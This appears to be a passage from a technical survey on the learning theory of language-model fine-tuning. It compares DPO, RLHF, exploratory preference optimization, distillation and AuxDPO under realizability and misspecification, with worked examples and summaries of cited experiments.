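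In the bandit version the horizon is 1, so completeness is irrelevant, but there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ actions, one for each 100-token response from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The MDP version has only 50,000 actions per step, but a horizon of 100. Both versions describe the same problem because each state contains its own history, so a rule for choosing tokens determines the probability of every response, and vice versa.

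### The penalized objective and the implicit reward

Training usually starts from a model that already writes fluent text, the reference policy π_ref, and penalizes the new policy for departing from it:

J_β(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here E averages over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The average of the log ratio is the KL divergence from the reference policy, and β > 0 determines how heavily the objective penalizes it.

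The optimal policy has a closed form. Let Z(x) be the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy, and define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x). If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the value of any policy π at prompt x becomes β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*). The divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is optimal, with value V*(x) = β · log Z(x).

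For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference policy gives the first a probability of 99% and the second 1%, and their rewards are 0 and 1. The optimal policy chooses the better response only 7% of the time at β = 0.5, but 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1.

The formula also works in reverse and recovers the reward from the optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + V*(x)

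The first term on the right is the implicit reward of π*, and the same log ratio defines an implicit reward for any other policy. At β = 0.1, the implicit rewards of the two responses are −0.54 and 0.46. Both are 0.54 below the true rewards, so the implicit rewards also differ by exactly 1.

This changes what it means for a policy class to be realizable. Without a penalty, we can infer little about values from an optimal policy. In the first section, expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 led to the same policy as 0.6 and 0.5. With a penalty of strength β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the odds in favour of the better action are about 3,000 to 1 in the first case and 2.7 to 1 in the second. A class that contains π* therefore also contains the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

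The missing constant does no harm when the feedback consists of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who sees two responses to the same prompt prefers y to y′ with probability

exp(r(x, y)) / ( exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′)) ) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A reward difference of 1 means a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Only the difference matters, so V*(x) cancels. RLHF first fits a reward model to such comparisons and then optimizes J_β against it. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly, by minimizing the sum of

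−log σ( β · log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β · log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) )

over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other one.

### The same formula token by token

In the MDP version, the penalty applies to every token, and a soft average takes the place of the maximum in the Bellman operator. For a candidate f, let

V_f(s) = β · log Σ π_ref(a|s) · exp(f(s, a)/β) and (T_β f)(s, a) = r(s, a) + V_f(s′)

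where the sum runs over tokens a, and s′ is the text s with a appended. The regularized Q* is the function that equals its own backup under T_β. Each candidate defines a policy with β · log(π_f(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = f(s, a) − V_f(s).

Suppose a response consists of two tokens, the reference policy picks A or B with equal probability for each, and the reward is 1 for AA and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.5, the value after a first A is 0.5 · log((e² + 1)/2) ≈ 0.717, and after a first B it is 0. These are the Q* values of the first token, and the value at the start is 0.477. The optimal policy therefore writes A first with probability 0.81 and then A again with probability 0.88, so it produces AA with probability 0.71. The implicit reward of AA is 0.5 · log(0.71/0.25) ≈ 0.523. Adding the starting value of 0.477 gives the true reward of 1, as in the bandit version.

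For a general candidate the two sides differ by its Bellman errors. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, generalize an observation by Rafailov and colleagues and show that, for every single response,

β · log( π_f(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − V_f(x) + Σ ( f − T_β f )

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. To see this, add up f(s, a) − V_f(s) over the tokens and pair each f(s, a) with the value of the *next* state. Fitting implicit rewards to comparisons therefore amounts to reducing Bellman errors, even though DPO never computes a backup.

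Bellman completeness is unnecessary here because the transitions are deterministic. Appending a given token to a state always leads to the same next state, so double-sampling bias does not arise and the learner needs no helper class. The regression target also stays fixed, because the learner compares each candidate with the feedback on whole responses. Since the transitions are known, each candidate reward gives a complete model of the problem, and a realizable model class is enough to construct complete classes, as described in the first section.

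The argument fails if part of the text comes from a random source, such as a user's replies in a long conversation. The implicit reward of π* then differs from the true reward at each transition by the average value of the next state minus its actual value. Xie and colleagues therefore restrict their results to deterministic transitions after a random start, and doubt that the DPO objective suits random transitions without modification.

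### Exploratory preference optimization

A realizable class does not help if the data never contain a good response. Online DPO repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy, collects a comparison and refits. Xie and colleagues prove that this method can fail even with one prompt and two responses. For every β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy the algorithm produces in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 worse than optimal. At β = 0.01 this is about 134,000 rounds. The algorithm fails because the reference policy almost never gives the better response and nothing in the algorithm makes it try that response.

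Their remedy, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), samples one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference policy. After each comparison it chooses the policy that minimizes

α · Σ log π(ỹ|x) + (DPO loss on all comparisons so far)

with the sum over all reference responses so far and α > 0. The extra term lowers the probability of the reference responses, and with it their implicit reward. Since V*(x) is the true reward minus the implicit reward of π*, a lower implicit reward corresponds to a higher estimate of the achievable value. XPO is therefore optimistic in the same sense as GOLF, but with one differentiable objective in place of GOLF's search over a set of surviving candidates.

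The proof starts from an exact identity. For a policy π, let g(x, y) be its implicit reward minus the true reward. Then

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β · E_ref[ log π − log π* ] + E_π[ g ] − E_ref[ g ]

where E_ref and E_π average over responses from the reference policy and from π. The middle term is −J_β(π) by definition, and the other two add up to the average of V*(x). XPO's extra term controls the first average. The remaining two compare the prediction error on the policy's own responses with that on reference responses, and XPO collects pairs of exactly this kind. The rest of the proof uses coverability in the same way as the analysis of GOLF.

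After T rounds, the best policy found loses at most of order

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T )

where R_max is the largest total reward and C the coverability of whole responses. The theorem makes no completeness assumption, but it has three other conditions:

- The policy class Π contains π*.
- For every policy in Π and every response, the logarithm of π/π_ref lies between −V_max/β and V_max/β.
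- C is small enough for the bound to be useful.

The third condition is the hardest to judge. C is at most 2 in the example where online DPO fails, but in general it can be as large as the number of possible responses, and nothing guarantees that it is small for a neural network. The factor e^(2R_max), which Xie and colleagues attribute to the Bradley–Terry model, grows quickly, from about 7 at R_max = 1 to about 22,000 at R_max = 5. When the rewards of two responses differ a lot, nearly all comparisons favor the same response and carry little information about the size of the difference.

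In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other variants of DPO with significantly less preference data. But the theorem assumes that the learner finds the minimum of the objective in every round, and the extra term makes the objective nonconvex, even for policies whose log ratios are linear in known features. The problem becomes convex when β is about as large as R_max and probably gets harder as β shrinks, which is also when exploration matters most.

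### What the base model has to cover

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the cost of feedback from the cost of computation. They count how many rewards the learner requests and how many responses it has to sample. Their policies have the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β )

with d features φ, which corresponds to training only the last layer of a network. The number of rewards can be polynomial in d however poor the reference policy (the base model) is. The number of samples depends on its coverage coefficient, the largest ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses. This is the concentrability of π* when the reference policy supplies the data.

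For a coverage coefficient of up to C, Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or, in the worst case, draw at least of order

min { e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C }

samples. At β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, both exponentials are about 22,000, so a less favourable C than that does not raise the bound further. The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response. The learner can draw about C responses from the reference policy until the good one turns up, or search for a parameter θ under which it becomes likely, which takes exponentially many attempts in high dimension. The bound holds even if the learner can sample from π_θ for any θ it likes.

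Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit in two phases:

1. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and requests rewards only for pairs whose feature difference points in a direction that the earlier pairs cover poorly. The number of such pairs is polynomial in d, however many pairs the algorithm draws.
2. It repeatedly fits θ to the observed reward differences and samples new responses from the reference policy, accepting each with a probability that grows with its estimated reward. Where the first phase left the estimate uncertain, it sets the reward difference to zero, because an overestimate there could make acceptance extremely rare.

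Up to logarithms, the number of reward requests is of order (R_max²/β) · d²/min(ε, β), and the number of samples is of order C · (R_max/β)² times the square of the number of reward requests. With R_max = 1, β = ε = 0.05, d = 100 and constants of 1, the algorithm needs 4 million reward requests and about 6 · 10¹⁵ · C samples, so the result shows what is possible in principle but does not provide a practical method.

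SpannerSampling also returns the reference policy plus a filter, rather than a model with new weights, and each response takes about C draws from the reference policy. Foster and colleagues explain this design by showing that an algorithm that explores only with policies of the form π_θ and returns one of them, as XPO does, cannot be both data-efficient and polynomial in running time, even if the running time is allowed to grow polynomially with C.

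Coverage of single tokens is a weaker requirement than coverage of whole responses. If π* gives each token at most twice its reference probability, it can still give a 20-token response about a million times its reference probability. Foster and colleagues replace the coverage coefficient for whole responses with one for tokens. They also assume that an autoregressive policy in the class, which produces its response one token at a time, represents π*. Their algorithm returns to partial responses and explores from there. The result follows from a more general one for any MDP whose regularized Q* is linear, given resets. Without regularization, learning can require exponentially many queries when Q* is linear, even with a full simulator.

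### Next-token prediction with a class that is too small

All these results assume that the policy class Π contains π*, which is doubtful for a network of fixed size. The effect of dropping this assumption is easiest to see in imitation learning, where the learner receives n example responses from an expert and no rewards. Next-token prediction selects the policy in Π that gives the expert's tokens the highest total log probability.

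The natural measure of error is the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of whole responses, D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P − √Q)², which lies between 0 and 2. If quality is scored from 0 to 1, two policies' average scores differ by at most D. Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that, when Π contains the expert, D² is at most 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/n, regardless of response length. For a million policies, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this guarantees an average quality within about 0.06 of the expert's.

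*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that this independence of length disappears when the expert lies outside the class. A made-up class of two policies shows why. The expert gives one fixed response of 1,000 tokens to each prompt. Policy 1 copies it perfectly on 99.9% of prompts, and on the rest gets each token right with probability ½. Policy 2 gets the first token right with probability 0.6 on every prompt, and copies the expert on every later token.

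| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger distance to the expert | 0.002 | 0.45 |
| Average log loss, 1,000 tokens | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Average log loss, 100 tokens | 0.07 | 0.51 |

When responses are 1,000 tokens long, next-token prediction chooses policy 2 even with unlimited data, although policy 2's squared Hellinger distance is 225 times that of policy 1. This happens because policy 1's loss on the rare prompts grows with every additional token, while its Hellinger distance on those prompts stops growing once the response is wrong. When responses are 100 tokens long, next-token prediction correctly chooses policy 1.

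In general, suppose the expert never gives a token more than W times the probability that a policy in Π gives it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that next-token prediction then achieves a squared distance of at most order

log(|Π|/δ)/n + log W · log(1/δ)/n + (H · log W/δ) · (smallest squared distance in Π)

The factor H · log W remains even with unlimited data. If W is infinite, a single token to which a good policy gives probability 0 rules that policy out.

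#### Better estimators and their limits

Two changes to the basic method improve its guarantee, but neither removes the factor H. In the first, the learner trains several policies on separate parts of the data and uses the remaining data to choose among them with a more robust test, which removes the factor 1/δ. The second requires the learner to also see the expert's token probabilities, as when a large model trains a smaller one. The learner then mixes a small share of these probabilities into each candidate's before taking logarithms, which replaces log W with log(Hn).

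The robust test, the ρ-estimator of Baraud and Birgé, does remove it when applied to the whole class. It compares every pair of policies on whole responses with a bounded function of their probability ratio u,

τ(u) = ( √(1/u) − 1 ) / ( √(1/u) + 1 )

and returns the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. In the example, the rare prompts contribute at most 0.001 to the average of τ because τ never exceeds 1, while the ordinary prompts contribute −0.127 in favour of policy 1. So the test picks policy 1 at any length. In general, the ρ-estimator's squared distance is within a constant factor of the best in the class, plus the usual statistical term. The data therefore contain enough information, but finding the best policy means solving a min-max problem over a large class.

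Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that a method that fits token positions one after another cannot avoid a factor of order H in the worst case. I would give this bound little weight because the construction gives each position its own parameters, unlike a real language model, and the smallest squared distance in the class is only 2^(−H). At H = 20 that distance is about one millionth, so multiplying it by 20 hardly matters in practice.

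A broader, computational lower bound applies to models that choose each token by a softmax over linear functions of fixed features. For these models, next-token prediction achieves a factor of order H in polynomial time. Under a standard cryptographic assumption about learning parities from noisy data, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than every positive power of H, even if it returns a policy outside the class. The bound does not rule out a factor of √H, and it does not apply to a learner that sees the expert's token probabilities.

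When the vocabulary has only two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues reduce the factor to order H/K by fitting blocks of K tokens with a relaxed form of the ρ-estimator. The method runs in polynomial time for any fixed K, but with H = 1,000, K = 10, an accuracy of 0.01 and constants set to 1, the theorem requires about 10⁸³ examples.

### When it helps to query the expert

A small Hellinger distance guarantees that a learner nearly matches the expert's quality under *every* possible score, which may be more than the learner needs. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs, using 840 responses from each to problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The response lengths alone imply a total variation distance of at least 30% between the two models' response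 distributions, but their accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues use this gap to explain the success of online imitation, in which the student generates responses and the expert scores them by the probability it assigns to them. The common version, on-policy distillation, minimizes the KL divergence of the student from the expert. Offline imitation instead trains the student by next-token prediction on the expert's responses. The classical argument for online imitation is that small errors lead an offline student into situations absent from its training data, so total error can grow with H². Zhang and colleagues show that online imitation can have an advantage even at H = 1 if the student cannot represent the expert.

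In their hard problem, each prompt has three possible responses. The expert usually gives the first, which is correct but which no student policy can produce. With probability 1/C it gives a second correct response, which is one of the two available to the student. An offline learner has to wait for these rare examples. The theorem states that its expected loss after N examples is at least of order

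min { 1, C · log|Π| / N }

With C = 1,000 and 20 prompts, there are about a million student policies, and the learner needs on the order of 14,000 examples. An online learner needs only one query per prompt, because it can try one of its two responses and observe whether the expert's probability is 1/1,000 or 0. A general bound for learning from such queries has the coverage of the best student policy by the *student's* starting model in place of C, so the base model's coverage matters for imitation too.

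#### When the expert's score is a good guide

Querying the expert helps only if its probabilities favour responses that are good for the student. Zhang and colleagues write the expert's score for a response, for instance its log probability, as

α · r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x)

where h collects preferences unrelated to the reward. Suppose a policy comes within ε of the best average score, and no such policy gains more than δ over the best student policy through h. Its reward is then at most (ε + δ)/α below that of the best student policy. The proof only rearranges the definition, so the substance lies in whether δ is small.

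How much reward a student earns by imitating an expert it cannot match depends on which policies the student can represent, as a two-dimensional example shows. Policies are normal distributions with unit variance, the expert's mean is (−2, 2), and a point earns a reward of 1 if its second coordinate is at least 0. Minimizing the KL divergence from the expert selects the available mean closest to the expert's. A student whose first coordinate must have mean 0 gets the mean (0, 2) and an expected reward of 0.977. A student whose two coordinates must have the same mean gets (0, 0) and an expected reward of only 0.5. The second student does worse because moving its mean closer to the expert's in the first coordinate, which does not affect the reward, moves it further away in the second.

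#### Experiments

To test the realizable case, Zhang and colleagues trained small models with reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems. Each trained model then served as the expert for a student that began as a fresh copy of the same starting model, so the student could represent the expert by construction. Offline imitation matched the expert's accuracy on all three tasks, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. The student's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 0.5 points during training on grade-school mathematics. When the expert was instead DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of those problems, offline imitation fell well short of the expert's accuracy, and the MMLU score dropped by more than 2 points.

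These results fit the theory, but an expert trained from the student's own starting model is also closer to the student, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of representability from that of similarity. Zhang and colleagues also do not compare the offline and online methods on the same expert from outside the student's class, and rely on earlier studies for that comparison.

Another experiment compared two experts in on-policy distillation. The 1.5-billion-parameter student started at 25.0% on AIME problems. Averaged over three runs per expert, it reached 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Zhang and colleagues estimated the bound (ε + δ)/α from 162 saved versions of the student and found it smaller for the Skywork expert at every ε. The estimate uses the measured rewards of students from the same training runs, so it explains the difference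 after the fact but does not yet show that one could choose the better expert in advance.

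## DPO and RLHF when the true reward lies outside the model class

When a student model cannot represent its expert, the training method determines which policy it learns instead. The same is true of learning from human comparisons. The derivation of DPO in the previous section, like the guarantee for XPO, assumes that the policy class contains π*, the optimal policy for the penalized objective. Under that assumption, DPO and RLHF produce the same policy with unlimited data. Without it, they generally produce different policies, and DPO can perform worse than the reference policy it started from.

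### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that its policy class can express. To see why, take a single pair of responses to one prompt. Suppose people prefer the first response with probability p, while a policy's implicit reward predicts probability q. With unlimited data, the average DPO loss on this pair is

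−p · log q − (1−p) · log(1−q) = KL(p‖q) + (entropy of p)

where KL(p‖q) is the divergence between two coin flips with these probabilities. The entropy does not depend on the policy, so over the whole dataset DPO minimizes

Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL( p(x, y, y′) ‖ q(x, y, y′) )

where n(x, y, y′) is the number of times the data compare y with y′ at prompt x.

If the class contains π*, every term can be zero at once, so the counts do not matter. Otherwise, fitting one pair more accurately means fitting another less accurately, and the counts determine the compromise.

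Gopalan and colleagues regard it as normal for the true reward to lie outside the model class. A network with d parameters can express at most a d-dimensional set of rewards, and the number of possible responses is far larger than d even for a model with 8 billion parameters. Nearly all conceivable reward functions therefore lie outside the set. The size of the error depends on how far outside it the rewards behind human judgments lie, which cannot be determined from this comparison.

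### Three responses and one parameter

The paper's main example has one prompt, three responses with rewards (2, 3, 1), and a single parameter θ. The policy gives the responses probabilities proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1), and the reference policy has θ = 0, so it picks each response with probability 1/3. Only reward differences affect comparisons, so we can subtract 1 from each reward and work with (1, 2, 0). The reference policy then earns 1 on average.

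The implicit reward of a policy in this class is βθ · (1, −1, 0), up to a constant. No θ reproduces the true reward differences. Response 1 is better than response 3 by 1, which requires βθ = 1, but response 2 is better than response 3 by 2, which requires βθ = −2.

Let β = 2. If people compare only responses 1 and 3, DPO matches their reward difference exactly, so 2θ = 1 and θ = 0.5. The policy then picks response 1 about 51% of the time and response 2, the best one, only 19% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.88, less than before training. If people compare only responses 1 and 2, the reward difference is −1, so 4θ = −1 and θ = −0.25, and the expected reward rises to 1.09.

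| Method and data | θ | Expected reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, only 1 against 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DPO, only 1 against 2 | −0.25 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| DPO, only 2 against 3 | −1.00 | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.21 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.33 | 1.13 | 1.06 |

The last column shows the objective that both methods are meant to maximize. On this objective, DPO also fails when people compare only responses 2 and 3. Its policy gets a high reward but moves so far from the reference policy that the penalty outweighs the gain. RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot fall below 1 in either column, because the reference policy is in the class and incurs no penalty.

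The calculation uses exact preference probabilities, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3, and no policy can exceed that by more than a factor of 3, so poor coverage of responses does not explain it either. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that even complete coverage of responses does not guarantee that DPO finds the best policy.

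The failure also does not require that some pairs be missing. Setting the derivative of the loss at θ = 0 to zero shows that DPO moves in the wrong direction whenever

n₁₃ > 2 · n₁₂ + 1.65 · n₂₃

where n₁₃ is the number of comparisons between responses 1 and 3, and so on. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens once about 65% of the comparisons are between 1 and 3.

The standard description of DPO assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy. Under that assumption, all three pairs are equally common in this example, and DPO improves on the reference. The bad outcome therefore depends on data from another source. Such data is realistic, because the responses in a preference dataset may come from a different model than the one being trained, or from a mixture of models, as Xu, Ye and colleagues point out in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language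 Models* (2025).

### AuxDPO

The repair that Gopalan and colleagues propose starts from what RLHF does with a reward that the class cannot express. Let g(y) be the gradient of log π_θ(y) with respect to the parameters at the reference policy, whose parameters are θ₀. If β is large, the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. The implicit reward of a response is then approximately β · g(y)ᵀ(θ − θ₀), and RLHF ends up at approximately

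θ₀ + (1/β) · F⁻¹ · E_ref[ g(y) · r(y) ], where F = E_ref[ g(y) · g(y)ᵀ ]

This is the least-squares formula. RLHF also replaces the true reward with the closest one the class can express, but it weights each response by its probability under the reference policy. The comparison counts do not affect the result once the reward model is accurate. In the example, g is (1, −1, 0), the average of g · r is −1/3 and F is 2/3, so the formula gives θ = −1/(2β). At β = 2 this is −0.25, while the exact optimum is −0.33.

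Two rewards with the same average of g · r therefore lead RLHF to the same policy. Any true reward splits into a part that the class can express and a remainder δ for which the average of g · δ is zero. In the example,

(1, 2, 0) = (−½, ½, 0) + (3/2, 3/2, 0)

and only the first part affects the RLHF policy. DPO goes wrong because it tries to fit the remainder as well.

AuxDPO adds an auxiliary variable δ(y) for each response to the implicit reward in DPO's loss, and requires the average of g · δ to be zero. With δ = (c, c, 0), the comparisons with response 3 require βθ + c = 1 and −βθ + c = 2, which gives βθ = −½ regardless of how often people compare each pair, as long as the comparisons link all three responses. If people compare only responses 1 and 3, the second equation is absent and every θ satisfies the first for some c.

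In a simulation of this problem with 50 comparisons between responses 1 and 3 and five for each other pair, DPO reached θ = 0.40 with an expected reward of 0.90, while AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 with an expected reward of 1.20. DPO's result matches the theory at β = 1. The exact RLHF optimum at that β is near θ = −1, with an expected reward of 1.42. AuxDPO moved in the right direction but only about half as far as RLHF would, because its derivation assumes a large β.

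#### From the theorem to a language model

For a dataset of n comparisons, AuxDPO introduces 2n auxiliary variables, one for each response, and penalizes the squared length of the average of δ(y) · g(y). The theorem concerns all possible responses, which far outnumber the parameters, so a nonzero δ can make this average zero. But in practice the network has far more parameters than the training set has responses. Gopalan and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 340,000 comparisons. At that scale the gradients are probably linearly independent, in which case only δ = 0 makes the average exactly zero.

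The implementation works around this by imposing the condition only approximately, one batch at a time, adding a term that rewards larger values of δ so that they do not vanish, and capping each value at 1. The tested method is therefore a heuristic suggested by the theorem, and evidence that it works has to come from the experiments.

If the gradients on the training responses are linearly independent, a small change in the parameters can produce any pattern of implicit rewards on those responses. Unlike in the three-response example, DPO then doesn't have to compromise between training comparisons, so any harm from misspecification would have to appear on responses outside the training set.

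#### Tests on Llama and Qwen

The most informative test measures the answers that a model writes. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and scored it on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 questions with ten answer options each. They compared AuxDPO with DPO and two variants, IPO, which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one, and DPOP, which adds a penalty to keep the preferred response likely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

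| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 25.4 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO's lead is largest when the training and test data come from different sources. Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered biology accuracy from 55.9% to 52.4%, while training with AuxDPO raised it to 75.1%.

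A second measure is how often a model gives the better of two supplied responses the higher score, reported as a percentage change from the untrained model. It covers three models and also RewardBench 2, a benchmark of about 1,870 prompts with better and worse responses. With UltraFeedback as training data, Qwen3 0.6B lost 8.2% on RewardBench 2 under DPO and gained 18.4% under AuxDPO. On MMLU-Pro, however, Llama 3.2 1B gained less with AuxDPO (12.5%) than with IPO (14.6%).

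This second measure is a poor guide to whether either method reached its objective. A model can rank two supplied responses correctly and still write something worse than both. The measure also uses the model's own scores, whereas DPO trains the model's ratio to the reference policy. If the reference almost never gives the better response, even the optimal policy may favour the worse one, as in the two-response example of the previous section. The measure would count that policy as wrong.

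Another experiment varied how much of the network was trained, from all layers down to only the last layer or a small low-rank adapter. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO at the lowest capacity, which is consistent with misspecification being the cause, but its advantage often remained when all layers were trained. None of the language-model tests include RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO comes close to the RLHF policy it is supposed to imitate. AuxDPO also uses more memory than DPO, reserving 81 GiB rather than 26 GiB on most of the processors in the 8-billion-parameter runs.

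### Which method wins in which case

RLHF had an accurate reward model in the example above. In practice the reward model is also a network of limited size, and it can be wrong. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods in all four combinations, with unlimited data, exact optimization and the penalized objective as the measure of success:

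| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains π* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | both methods find π* |
| yes | no | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes strictly better |
| no | yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes strictly better |
| no | no | a tie if both classes express the same rewards, otherwise either can win |

In the second case, the reward model recovers the true reward, and RLHF then picks the best policy for it in the policy class. DPO returns a policy from the same class, so it cannot do better. In the third case, a policy class that contains π* can also express the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, so DPO recovers π*, while RLHF optimizes a wrong reward. In the fourth case, if the two classes express the same rewards, fitting the reward model and fitting DPO's implicit reward are the same regression, and both methods return the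 policy that is optimal for the fitted reward.

The three-response example would fall under the fourth case if RLHF's reward model could express only multiples of (1, −1, 0). RLHF would then learn the same wrong reward as DPO from the same comparisons and return the same θ = 0.5, so its advantage in that example comes entirely from its richer reward class.

#### One example for all four cases

Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which people compare all pairs equally often. The policies are again proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1) with a uniform reference, but the rewards are now (1, 1, 0). Responses 1 and 2 beat each other equally often, which favours θ = 0. Both usually beat response 3, and do so at the same rate, so response 1's wins pull θ up as much as response 2's wins pull it down. DPO therefore stays at the reference policy for every β.

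RLHF maximizes the penalized objective. This class cannot make responses 1 and 2 both likely and response 3 unlikely, but it can avoid response 3 by favouring one of the two good responses. At β = 0.1, the optimal θ is about 10 (or −10), which gives one good response nearly all the probability. The objective is then about 1 − 0.1 · log 3 = 0.89, compared with 0.67 for the reference policy. The best unrestricted policy would divide its probability between the two good responses and reach 0.96.

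One can restrict the reward model in the same way, so that it expresses only multiples of (1, −1, 0) plus a constant. The comparisons then pull it equally in both directions, it learns a constant reward, and RLHF has no reason to leave the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the value of the objective in each case is:

| Restricted class | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| policies only | 0.89 | 0.67 |
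| rewards only | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| both | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The gap in the second row depends on β. At the RLHF optimum, sinh θ = βθ(2 + cosh θ), which has a nonzero solution only for β below 1/3. Above that value, concentrating on one response increases the penalty more than the reward, so RLHF also stays at the reference policy. This agrees with the least-squares formula for large β, in which RLHF's policy depends only on the difference between responses 1 and 2.

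#### What fresh comparisons can change

Online DPO collects new comparisons as the policy changes, but this does not always correct the weighting. Shi and colleagues examine the PILAF sampler, which chooses pairs so that the gradient of online DPO approximates the gradient of the penalized objective. The approximation is good only if the implicit reward is already close to the true one, which it is not in a version of the example with rewards (12, 12, 0), β = 1 and θ limited to the range from −2 to 2. There, RLHF moves θ to an endpoint and reaches a value of 9.9, while DPO and online DPO with PILAF both stay at the reference policy, whose value is 8.0. If θ rises above 0, the evenly split comparisons between responses 1 and 2 and the wins of response 2 over 3 push it down more strongly than the wins of response 1 over 3 push it up.

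Fresh data do help in other problems, even when neither class is adequate. With rewards (24, 12, 0) and the same range for θ, ordinary DPO stops at about θ = 0.76, as does RLHF if its reward model has the same limits. Online DPO collects more and more comparisons involving response 1, reaches θ = 2 and raises the objective from about 15.6 to 20.3.

When neither class is adequate and one is larger than the other, the method with the larger class does not always do better. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, RLHF's reward class has a single, wrong member, (0.1, −0.1, 0). At β = 0.1 this reward leads to a policy with value 0.73, better than DPO's 0.67, because it happens to shift the policy towards one of the good responses. In another example, the larger reward class contains (2, 2, 0), which exaggerates the true reward. RLHF therefore moves further from the reference policy than it should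 and does worse than DPO, but only by about five millionths. A theorem that one method can be strictly better may therefore describe a negligible difference.

All these results follow from the fact that RLHF returns the best policy in the class for the reward it has learned, while DPO returns the optimal policy for its implicit reward. Which method does better therefore depends on which learned reward is closer to the true reward where errors affect the policy. The next section gives bounds in terms of that error.

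### Sparse rewards and limited data

Even if the reward and policy classes both contain the right answer, DPO may need more comparisons than RLHF to find it. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a policy generates the response token by token and has to choose even the first token in view of everything that could follow. Its parameters must therefore represent the regularized Q*, which includes the value of the remaining text under the reference policy.

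Shi and colleagues show that DPO can lose the sparsity that makes a reward easy to learn. Their task has two tokens, and each token's contribution to the reward is linear in d features. For the first token, only k of the d coefficients are nonzero. The value of the second token, as a function of the first, generally has all d coefficients nonzero. DPO has to learn the sum of the first token's reward and this value, which is generally not sparse.

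They measure error by the mean squared difference between true and estimated reward differences on the training pairs. With n comparisons, a reward model that may use at most k nonzero coefficients has an error of order

k · log d / n

up to a term for the failure probability, while DPO's error is of order

d / n

and no estimator in their setting can improve on that once n is at least of order d² log d. For a reward that depends on 10 of 4,096 features, the ratio between the two is about 49 if the constants are 1.

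Real rewards may not be that sparse. Shi and colleagues cite a study that found effective reward models in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the coefficients were nonzero. For d = 4,096, the ratio is then only 1.6 to 2.9.

The estimator with the faster rate also has to search over sets of k features, which is computationally hard. An efficient alternative penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, but its proven error is of order √(k · log d / n). With 4.2% of 4,096 coefficients nonzero, this is below d/n only when there are fewer than about 12,000 comparisons, and the lower bound for DPO applies only when there are at least about 140 million. The theorem therefore does not show that the efficient method is better than DPO.

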